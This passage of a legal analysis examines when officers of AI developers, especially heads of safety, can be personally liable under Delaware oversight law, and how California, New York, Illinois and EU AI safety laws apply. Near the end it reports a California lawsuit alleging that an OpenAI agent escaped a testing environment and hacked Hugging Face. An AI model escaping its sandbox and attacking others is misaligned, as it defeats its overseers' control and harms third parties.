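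The plaintiffs weakened their case against the officers by arguing that there was "no daylight" between the directors' failures and the officers', since officers who ran the factories might well have known things that never reached the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* treats the ruling as a gain for both groups, but officers gain mainly in stockholder suits. Zurn's narrow view of red flags would help an officer in any suit, but her main ground for dismissing the claims against the officers would not apply if the board itself sued.

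### Token responses and concealment at eXp

According to the complaint in *Sanford*, two of eXp's most successful agents drugged and raped other agents at company events from at least 2018. eXp pays agents a share of the revenue from people they recruit, and both men were in the recruitment line of Glenn Sanford, eXp's founder, chief executive and chairman. He therefore earned money from their work, which gave him a reason to keep them.

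In September 2020 an agent posted online that she had been drugged at an event, and seven other women replied with similar accounts. The next month another agent sent three executives an eleven-page memo describing the assaults. By April 2022 one director, whom the court calls the Whistleblower, had heard from twenty agents. Following advice from the company's outside lawyers, she urged the board to commission an independent investigation.

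The board told the court that it had acted. In 2020 the company ended its contract with one of the two agents, in 2022 it began an internal investigation, and in February 2023 it suspended the other agent. McCormick found these steps "so weak as to support the inference of a bad-faith decision". The company had kept paying the first agent and let him continue selling property. Insiders had led the investigation, against the lawyers' advice. The suspension came a day after the first lawsuit, and by then the agent had already secured his long-term payments.

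McCormick's conclusion can be reconciled with Laster's statement that a weak response is not bad faith by asking whether the response was a genuine attempt to solve the problem. McDonald's changed its policies across the company. At eXp, dozens of people had allegedly taken part in the assaults, and nobody could have thought that ending one agent's contract would solve the problem. McCormick wrote that a response does not protect directors if it was "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging, and ran parallel to a campaign of concealment".

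Oversight claims against four directors survived. Two defendants were sued as officers, and the claims against them survived as well:

- Sanford was sued as both a director and an officer. McCormick upheld a claim that he had been actively disloyal by hiding reports of assault from other directors and pushing out the Whistleblower after she spoke up.
- James Bramble, the chief legal counsel, was sued only as an officer. He allegedly sat on the committee that approved favourable payments for the first agent, and told the board's audit committee in November 2020 that he knew of no material allegations of discrimination. He and a director also allegedly warned the Whistleblower to expect a backlash.

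Neither man disputed at this stage that the plaintiff had stated a claim against him. They argued only that the plaintiff should have asked the board to sue first. McCormick therefore never decided whether the allegations against Bramble showed bad faith, which makes *Sanford* weaker authority on officers than the claim's survival suggests.

The claim against Sanford and two other directors as a group of controlling stockholders failed. McCormick found no Delaware case holding that controlling stockholders owe a duty of oversight in that capacity, and she declined to create such a duty. A founder's voting power at an AI developer would therefore not be enough to support an oversight claim.

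*Sanford* also exposed a disagreement about officers' own misconduct. In December 2025 another Chancery judge had dismissed a suit against Christopher Lundgren, a director and officer of Credit Glory. A New York court had held the company liable for about $1.6 million because Lundgren had harassed employees, and his co-founder wanted him to repay it. The judge held that employment law governs harassment and that harassment cannot support a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. That holding is hard to reconcile with Laster's ruling on Fairhurst's own behaviour.

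One of the judge's reasons could matter beyond harassment cases. The judge thought a fiduciary claim must involve powers that only a fiduciary has, not powers that "any midlevel manager" might hold. An officer accused of poor oversight could then argue that middle managers supervise people too. McCormick rejected this reasoning because a fiduciary claim depends on whether the defendant was a fiduciary and why he acted as he did. The two rulings carry equal authority, so only the Delaware Supreme Court can settle the disagreement.

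### What separates the claims that survive

A plaintiff bringing a red-flags claim must always establish knowledge and conscious inaction, and both were missing in *Segway*. Other facts are not required, but they help by making an innocent explanation less plausible. Concealment is the most damaging of these, because an executive who hides a test result from the board can hardly claim to have thought it unimportant, while one who circulates it and then does too little may only have misjudged it. Personal misconduct helped persuade Laster in Fairhurst's case, but nobody accused the eXp defendants of committing assault.

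Whether the underlying conduct was illegal mattered in every case. Harassment and assault are unlawful, so nobody could defend ignoring them as a business decision. The falling sales in Cai's case broke no law, and Zurn treated most of the reports to Boeing's board as descriptions of business risk.

Who sues also affects which cases reach a ruling on bad faith. A bankruptcy trustee, who does not face the demand requirement, brought the oversight claims that survived in the Teligent case, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*. But Jason Grenfell-Gardner had been both the drug maker's chief executive and a director, so his case does not show how a court would treat someone who was only an officer. Apart from Fairhurst and Cai, Delaware judges have rarely had to decide whether an officer without a board seat ignored a warning in bad faith.

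### Whether business risk can ever be enough

Delaware judges disagree about whether a fiduciary who deliberately ignores a lawful danger can be liable for poor oversight.

Most of the case law favours limiting the claim to legal risk. In *Segway*, Will described a red flag as evidence of illegality, and she wrote that a plaintiff suing an officer must at least show that the officer failed to make a good-faith effort to monitor "central compliance risks ...". Zurn quoted a 2023 decision in which the judge wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Companies make money by taking risks, and after a loss a judge can seldom tell whether the risk was foolish or unlucky, but no manager has discretion to break the law. Many regulations are vague, so the distinction is less clear than the quotation suggests, but it gives judges a way to avoid second-guessing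 business decisions.

In the March 2023 McDonald's opinion, Laster took a broader view. He wrote that an officer or director who learns of evidence that the corporation "is suffering or will suffer harm" must respond, and he did not limit this to harm from breaking the law. He reasoned that nobody can serve a company loyally while consciously ignoring evidence that it is being harmed. That reasoning is just as strong when the harm comes from lawful conduct. The business judgment rule does not defeat this argument, because an officer who deliberately looks away has made no good-faith decision. But the case concerned harassment, which is illegal, so Laster did not need the broader rule to decide it.

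Zurn's *Boeing* opinion supports both sides. She quoted a decision requiring obvious legal violations, but also one in which the judge asked whether the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) follows the second wording, advising clients that a red flag must signal illegality or "impending corporate damage". In a footnote, Zurn also quoted a 2022 decision about a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. The judge in that case knew of no Delaware decision imposing oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to such liability.

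The narrow view is more persuasive for directors than for some officers. A board must weigh every risk against profit, so it needs discretion to accept some risks. A head of safety may have been hired to watch for one kind of danger, and deliberately refusing to watch for it is hard to describe as taking a risk on the company's behalf. A court could still leave the company to fire that person or sue for breach of the duty of care.

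Both views protect a head of safety who studies a lawful but serious danger and honestly decides that the company can accept it. They differ over an officer who sees that a lawful release could ruin the company and deliberately tells nobody. On Laster's view, that officer could be liable for poor oversight, but no Delaware decision had gone that far by August 2026.

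## Who can sue an officer, and who pays

The stockholders who sued David Fairhurst persuaded the court that he might have acted in bad faith. Laster still dismissed their claim, in a two-page order on 1 March 2023, because it belonged to McDonald's and they had never asked the board to bring it. An officer's legal risk therefore depends partly on who controls the company's right to sue. If someone does sue, the company, its insurers or the officer may have to pay.

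### How the demand rule protected Fairhurst

A stockholder who skips the demand must show that at least half the directors could not have considered it impartially. Delaware courts ask three questions about each director, which Duane Morris (2023) sets out:

- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Would the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
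- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or would face such liability?

A yes to any one of them disqualifies the director.

The McDonald's plaintiffs relied on the second question, arguing that the nine directors risked liability themselves and that the claims against them were too closely tied to the claim against Fairhurst for them to think impartially about suing him. Laster agreed that this argument can work. It had worked in 2010 against the directors of the homebuilder Toll Brothers, who were already defendants in a related securities suit. But he had just cleared the McDonald's directors in a separate opinion, so they faced no liability of their own and could decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst. The dismissal barred only the stockholders who had brought the case. McDonald's could still sue him, though it does not appear to have done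 so.

Under this rule, the facts that strengthen a case against an officer can also keep stockholders from bringing it. Suppose a head of safety hides a failed test from the board. Concealment is strong evidence of bad faith, but it also means the directors did not know about the danger, so they face little risk of liability and stockholders must leave the decision whether to sue to them. If the head of safety reports the test and the directors ignore it, stockholders can sue more easily, but the head of safety has a good defence. Stockholders have their best chance against an officer when the officer and the directors ignored the same warning, as allegedly happened at eXp.

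Stockholders could also argue that the directors are too dependent on someone who shares the blame. Few directors depend on a head of safety, but some may depend on the chief executive. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal In Trade Desk Derivative Suit* describes a case that shows how hard this is to prove. The board of The Trade Desk, an advertising company, gave its co-founder and chief executive, Jeff Green, stock options worth up to $5.2 billion while he controlled most of the company's votes. Stockholders challenged the independence of four directors, and the court found against only one, the chief technology officer, who had worked under Green since 2007 and earned most of his income there. Venture capital ties, past consulting work and directors' fees did not disqualify the others. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in November 2025. Stockholders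 of a founder-led AI developer would face the same difficulty unless the founder's subordinates held many board seats.

Demanding that the board sue an officer seldom helps a stockholder, because the business judgment rule usually protects a board that refuses. Even when a court excuses the demand as futile, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to review the claim and ask the court to end the suit. Sullivan & Cromwell expects stockholder suits over officers' oversight to remain uncommon, because the decision to sue normally stays with the board.

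### When the company or a new owner sues

The demand rule does not apply when the company itself sues, as Segway did in its unsuccessful case against Judy Cai. As Perkins Coie notes, a subsidiary of the Chinese group Ninebot had bought Segway in 2015, so the parent did not need to persuade a board of Cai's former colleagues.

McDonald's did much better against Stephen Easterbrook. When the board dismissed him in November 2019, he denied relationships with any employees other than the one under investigation. The directors let him keep a large severance package, but they made him give up his claims against the company and kept its claims against him, according to Goodwin. In July 2020 the company learned of relationships with several more employees, to whom he had allegedly granted hundreds of thousands of dollars in stock awards. It sued him the next month for breach of fiduciary duty and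 for obtaining the severance agreement by fraud.

The parties settled in December 2021. Easterbrook returned stock awards and cash worth more than $105 million, which McDonald's (2021) said he would have forfeited if he had told the truth and the board had dismissed him for cause. The case shows that a board can recover a large sum from a former executive when it has proof of dishonesty and has kept its right to sue. But the company recovered pay he should never have received, so the case does not show that an officer would have to cover the losses from poor oversight.

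Boards often have reasons not to sue an officer. A lawsuit makes the failure public, and one accused of hiding a danger will look for evidence that the directors knew about it. A board may prefer to dismiss a head of safety quietly and cancel any unvested stock.

In a merger, the target's claims against its former officers normally pass to the buyer, and the old stockholders usually lose the right to pursue them. The buyer has less reason to protect the old management, and it can read the internal files before deciding whether to sue. But merger agreements commonly require buyers to preserve the former officers' indemnification rights and pay for several more years of insurance, so a buyer that sues may also have to fund the officers' defence.

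### When a bankruptcy trustee sues

A bankruptcy trustee can bring the company's claims without asking the old board, and any recovery goes to the company's creditors. This can expose officers who were left out of an earlier shareholder suit, as happened at the drug maker Teligent. In May 2021 Gary Buchanan brought a derivative suit against Teligent's chief executive and six other former directors. The company went bankrupt that October, and the plan administrator, who does much the same job as a trustee, later took over the suit. The administrator dropped some of the directors and added two officers, chief scientific officer Stephen Richardson and chief financial officer Damian Finio.

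In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2025) held that the suit was no longer derivative, so the demand rule did not apply. The administrator also had all of Teligent's records, including emails between managers. In one exchange from 2016, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about a regulator's inspection to a board presentation, and Richardson replied, "my view is no." Stockholders can inspect some company records before suing, but since 2025 Delaware's statute has mostly limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which will rarely show that managers chose to leave something out.

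McCormick wrote that, given these advantages, it "should be no surprise" that the complaint stated a claim against most of the defendants. She dismissed Finio from the case but kept Richardson in it, whom she listed as an officer but not a director. Richardson is a closer comparison for a head of AI safety than the chief executive, who also sat on the board.

The defendants later asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) allowed this only on whether some claims were filed too late. She noted that disputes about motive or intention are ordinarily unsuitable for decision without a trial. An officer accused of bad faith who loses a motion to dismiss should therefore expect to settle or go to trial. The time limit could matter most to officers like Richardson, whom the administrator added as a defendant more than two years after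 the case began.

An accident serious enough to bankrupt an AI developer would therefore also remove the main procedural protection its safety executives have against stockholders.

### Private and nonprofit-controlled developers

Stockholders of a private Delaware corporation can also bring derivative suits, but a private company has fewer stockholders, and many are employees or investors who can put pressure on management without suing. A stock-market listing adds potential plaintiffs. Stockholders generally cannot sue on the company's behalf over failures that happened before they owned shares, so people who first buy Anthropic's stock after it is listed could not bring a derivative suit over an earlier release.

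The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. If the board refused to sue a safety executive, the foundation could replace the directors with others who might. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a weaker version of this power because it elects most of the directors but does not run the company. Neither body has to wait for a stockholder to prove demand futility, but the directors they choose must still decide for themselves whether a suit would serve the company.

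Members of the public cannot bring an oversight claim because officers owe the duty to the company. In November 2026 several nonprofit groups sued five AI developers in a California court to stop them from developing AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* names only companies as defendants. If a developer lost money in such a suit, its board, a stockholder or a trustee could try to recover the loss from the officer responsible.

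### What a charter can exclude

In 2022 Delaware extended exculpation to officers, so a company's charter can protect them from damages for some breaches of duty. This protection is not automatic, and Perkins Coie notes that most companies need stockholder approval to add it to their charters.

The protection has large gaps. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* does not let a charter exculpate an officer for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. A charter also cannot exculpate an officer "in any action by or in the right of the corporation", which covers suits by the company, by a trustee standing in its place, or by stockholders on its behalf.

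A charter's exculpation clause does not protect an officer from an oversight claim, both because the claim requires bad faith and because it belongs to the company. The company can also sue an officer for gross negligence, which does not require bad faith, whatever its charter provides. In the Teligent case, the administrator also accused the chief executive and Richardson of breaching the duty of care by failing to tell the board what it needed to know, and that claim was still pending in August 2026. Directors are better protected because their exculpation applies even when the company sues.

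Exculpation mainly helps officers in suits over losses stockholders suffered directly, such as when an officer carelessly left something out of the documents for a merger vote. Even then, it covers only officers within section 3114(b), the jurisdiction statute, so most heads of safety would qualify only by signing a written consent, as JD Supra's *Amendment to Delaware Law Allows Corporations to Extend Liability Protections* points out.

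### What the company can pay

Indemnification means that the company covers an officer's costs from a lawsuit. Section 145 of the Delaware Code treats suits by outsiders differently from suits by or on behalf of the company. If an injured customer sues a head of safety personally, the company may pay the legal fees and any settlement or judgment, provided the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests.

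In a suit by or on behalf of the company, the company may pay only the officer's expenses, and only if the officer acted in good faith. It cannot cover a judgment, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains, and generally cannot cover a settlement. Otherwise, an officer could pay the company $10 million and get the money back. If the court finds the officer liable, the company cannot pay even the expenses unless the judge decides that the officer fairly deserves them. The judge cannot make that exception after a finding of bad faith.

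Lawsuits can take years, so the company may also pay an officer's legal fees as they fall due. A current officer must first promise to repay the money if later found not to be entitled to indemnification. Many companies' bylaws require these advances, and the board generally cannot withdraw the right to them after the events that led to the suit. A company that sues its own head of safety may therefore have to pay both sides' lawyers until the case ends.

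An officer who wins a suit is not always entitled to reimbursement. The statute requires companies to cover the expenses of directors and officers who defend a suit successfully, but for conduct after 2020 this applies only to officers who fall under section 3114(b). The company may reimburse anyone else but does not have to. A head of safety who falls outside that section should therefore ask for a written right to indemnification and advances before taking the job.

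### What insurance covers

Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance partly because they cannot cover some losses themselves. A typical policy has up to three parts. Side A pays for individuals when the company cannot or does not indemnify them. Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss* describes Side B as covering claims the company indemnifies and Side C as covering claims against the company itself. An officer who settles a derivative suit relies on Side A.

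Section 145 lets a company buy this insurance even for liabilities it has no power to indemnify. Insurers, not the directors, funded the settlement of the first Boeing oversight suit. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors* (2022) explains that since 2022 a company may also use a captive insurer, an insurance company it owns.

The statute requires a captive policy to exclude unlawful personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, and knowing violations of law. These exclusions apply only after a final decision in the underlying case that can no longer be appealed. Commercial policies often contain similar terms. The statute does not list bad faith, so an officer who consciously ignored a danger without breaking any law could still be insured. An officer who settles before judgment avoids a finding that would trigger an exclusion, and the plaintiff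 gets paid from the policy. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle for an amount the insurer will pay.

The wording of the policy can still leave a head of safety without cover. Many policies exclude suits by the company against its own managers but make exceptions for derivative suits and suits by bankruptcy trustees. Under such a policy, an officer in Richardson's position would be insured, but one in Cai's might not be. For certain claims, some policies cover only formally appointed officers, and some insurers have begun to offer exclusions for claims arising from AI.

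### What changed in 2025

Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025, mainly to make it harder to challenge deals in which insiders have a personal interest. For example, an officer who sells property to the company can avoid liability for the conflict of interest if informed, disinterested directors approve the sale in good faith and without gross negligence. This protection does not cover a failure of oversight, such as ignoring a warning about a dangerous model, because that is not a deal between the officer and the company.

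The amendments also free controlling stockholders from damages for breaching the duty of care, even without a charter provision, but the amendments give officers nothing similar. A founder who belongs to a controlling group and also runs the company's safety work would have this protection only as a stockholder.

Officers gained more from the new limits on inspecting company records, because a stockholder who cannot see internal emails will struggle to show what an officer knew. Directors of listed companies also gained a stronger presumption of independence when courts review insider deals. Judges might apply similar reasoning to demand futility, though the provision does not require them to. Neither change would hinder a trustee, who already has the emails and does not need to make a demand.

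### Following a $50 million claim

Suppose an AI developer pays $50 million to settle claims from customers after releasing a model that had failed an important test. The head of safety is an officer but not a director. The company's bylaws promise to advance legal fees, which would reach $5 million by the end of a trial. An insurance policy with a $25 million limit covers both damages and legal fees, and no other defendant draws on it. These figures are invented.

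If stockholders sue and the directors never knew about the test, the case probably ends at the demand stage. The company pays the legal fees, which might come to $1 million.

If the directors also knew and did nothing, the stockholders may get past that stage. The charter does not protect the head of safety, but the company advances the legal fees. If the parties then settle for $20 million, the insurer pays, because the company cannot pay a settlement owed to itself. The company can still cover the $5 million in fees if the directors who are not defendants, or an independent lawyer, conclude that the head of safety acted in good faith.

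A judgment is much worse for the head of safety. If the court finds bad faith and awards the full $50 million, the officer also has to repay the $5 million in fees. The insurer covers $25 million of the $55 million total, and the officer owes the remaining $30 million. If the court also finds a knowing violation of law and the exclusion applies, the officer owes all $55 million.

Now suppose the accident has bankrupted the developer and a trustee sues. The suit has no demand stage, and the company cannot fund the defence because the officer's right to advances is now just another claim against an insolvent company. The insurer pays the $5 million in fees instead, which leaves $20 million for a settlement or judgment.

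| Outcome | Officer pays if stockholders sue | Officer pays if a trustee sues |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for failure to make a demand | Nothing; the company pays $1 million in fees | Not available |
| Settlement for $20 million | Nothing; the company pays the fees and the insurer pays the settlement | Nothing; the insurer pays both and the policy is used up |
| Judgment for $50 million, with the policy still in force | $30 million | $30 million |
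| Judgment for $50 million, with the exclusion in force | $55 million | $55 million, if the insurer can reclaim the fees it paid |

The officer owes the same amount after a judgment in either suit, but a judgment is much more likely when a trustee sues. Few people could pay $30 million, so a plaintiff would usually accept the insurance money instead of risking a trial, especially in a bankruptcy, where the officer's shares in the developer may be worthless. A founder or early employee of a solvent developer may own shares worth far more than the policy limit, which gives a plaintiff a reason to hold out for more than the insurer will pay.

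## Which AI safety obligations are law and which are company policy

Judges disagree about whether an officer can be liable for ignoring a danger that breaks no law, but no officer has discretion to let the company break the law. A head of safety who sets aside a test result is therefore easier to sue if a statute required the company to act on it than if only an internal policy did. The statute does not have to be a Delaware one. The payments to doctors in *Caremark* broke federal law, so California or European rules on AI should count too.

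By December 2026, California and the European Union had AI safety laws in force that covered the largest developers. Laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties were due to start a year later.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of these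 things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The duty to comply matters most to a safety executive. If a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer releases a model without that test, it breaks state law even if nobody is hurt. Before 2026, the same release would have broken only the developer's own policy.

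The developer largely decides what it has to comply with. Its framework must describe how it sets danger thresholds and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model, but SB 53 sets no thresholds. The developer can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. It breaks the law if it skips a test it promised, but probably not if it removes the promise from the framework first. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little, or to promise only that named executives will use their judgment.

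Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Act bars all developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but this would not protect a company that announced a model had passed its safety tests when its head of safety knew the model had failed.

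### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies most of the California law. The amended text from the New York State Assembly (2026) imposes the same duty to follow a published framework and the same ban on false statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows fifteen days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms the starting date of 1 January 2027.

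Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must file a disclosure statement starting in 2027, and must write and follow a framework starting in 2028. A yearly audit by an independent third party also becomes mandatory in 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this requirement as the law's most notable addition. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

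Congress could still override these state laws, but as of late November 2026 no federal statute did so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

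### Who answers for a violation

None of the three states requires a developer to appoint a safety officer. New York and Illinois ask for three named contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving questions from the government. A company lawyer could do that job, which carries no liability for the answers.

The Illinois audit comes closer to regulating the head of safety's job. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". A company that gives its head of safety no budget and no say over releases may have to publish that finding in a redacted report. The executive could use the report to help show that the failure was the company's, and it would also warn the directors.

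Only the company pays the penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so stockholders would be very unlikely to sue an officer just to recover it. They would more likely use the violation as evidence of bad faith in a suit over a larger loss, such as compensation to victims.

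An officer might object that such a suit evades the rule against private enforcement. By their express terms, the New York and Illinois Acts create no private right to sue. But the objection would probably fail, because all three laws leave duties under other laws intact, and a derivative suit enforces the officer's duty to the company, not the AI statute.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers developers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect the models from theft and to report serious incidents.

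These duties do not depend on what the company has promised, so a developer that deletes a test from its own policy still has to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. But the Act does not define how much risk is too much, so an officer could often argue that the company had honestly judged its safeguards sufficient.

The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, including for giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The company pays the fine, but stockholders might well try to recover the loss from the officers responsible. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which can be a law firm.

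The requirement for a published safety framework comes from the EU's code of practice of July 2025, not from the Act. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to write and follow a framework, and to give a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, the job of monitoring systemic risk. That executive may not also run research or product development, so a signatory whose chief scientist held its main safety post would have to give the monitoring job to someone else.

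Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to it. A company that ignores its commitments would have to show in some other way that it met the Act's requirements.

### Protection for safety staff who report

An officer whose warning the board has rejected may consider going to a regulator. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes almost any AI safety executive who is an employee. The executive may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to correct the problem, but the law does not mention journalists.

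The executive needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is useful because a dangerous release may be legal. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the employee can sue if the company retaliates. An employee who shows that the report contributed to a dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

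Illinois bans the same retaliation, but its Act sets no penalty for it and gives employees no right to sue. They would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act contains no protection against retaliation, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. Since August 2026, a 2019 EU directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, though it helps less when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

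California and Illinois also require large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. These rules protect employees who report dangers and make it harder for a head of safety to claim ignorance later.

These laws allow staff to go to a regulator but do not require them to. The company, however, must report critical safety incidents to the state, so a head of safety who hides one from colleagues may cause the company to break the law.

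### Company policies and the White House accord

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in 2026, is voluntary. In December 2025 the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and said the scaling policy would remain its own statement of good practice. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore not bind Anthropic under California law. The state could argue that both documents are part of the company's SB 53 framework because both describe how it manages catastrophic risk, but Anthropic could reasonably reply that it labelled only one of them as its compliance framework.

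OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also began as a voluntary policy. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If this were OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could still use that exception without breaking the law.

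A head of safety who deliberately ignores a policy that the board has told them to carry out is defying the board. A court could treat that as disloyal even if the policy has no legal force and the company has broken no law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than either policy. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a common testing method, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’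 accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

The accord could still change a safety executive's role inside the company. A board that carried it out would probably expand that person's area of responsibility to include the checking team and reports to the committee.

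### How a promise gains legal force

The most direct way to give a company's promises legal force is a statute that requires the company to keep them, as SB 53 does. The accord could gain some force in the same way. A developer's framework under SB 53 must explain its approach to "industry-consensus best practices", and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set such practices. A company that wrote them into its framework would have to follow them.

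A company's safety promises can also mislead people who rely on them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when one of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The state had served OpenAI with a subpoena about six weeks earlier, described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had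 strengthened its safeguards.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on older and broader laws than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. If the state wins its deception claim, a company could be liable for breaking a safety promise that no AI statute required it to keep.

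Investors have a similar remedy under securities law. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale over its claims about dam safety, some of them in voluntary sustainability reports, after one of its dams in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. Courts often dismiss vague statements such as "safety is our priority" as corporate optimism, but investors can check a company's claim that it tests every model before release.

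This is also where executives are most exposed to personal liability. The AI statutes penalise only companies, but securities law can make individuals liable for false statements they made knowingly or recklessly. California's law on unfair business practices can apply to individuals who took part in a deception, though the state's suit is against OpenAI itself.

| Source of the obligation | Status in December 2026 | Must the company follow its own framework? | False safety statements | Responsible person | Penalty | Protection for safety staff |
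|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | Unlawful | None required | Company: up to $1 million per violation | Staff can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes | Unlawful | Three contacts | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million | General labour law only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Unlawful | Three contacts; audit examines senior staff's authority | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Bans retaliation but relies on an older law for lawsuits |
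| EU AI Act | In force | No; the Act sets the duties itself | Fines for misleading the Commission | Representative in the EU | Company: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Directive covers reports of breaches |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise to | Other laws may apply | Senior executive who monitors risk | None for breaking the code alone | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
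| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Only where a statutory framework repeats the promise | Other laws may apply | Responsible Scaling Officer | None | Internal reporting; the statutes above still apply |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary in origin | Only if it serves as the statutory framework | Other laws may apply | Chief executive or a delegate decides on releases | None | The statutes above still apply |
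| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Other laws may apply | Internal team and board committee | None | None |

### Dangers that no binding rule covers

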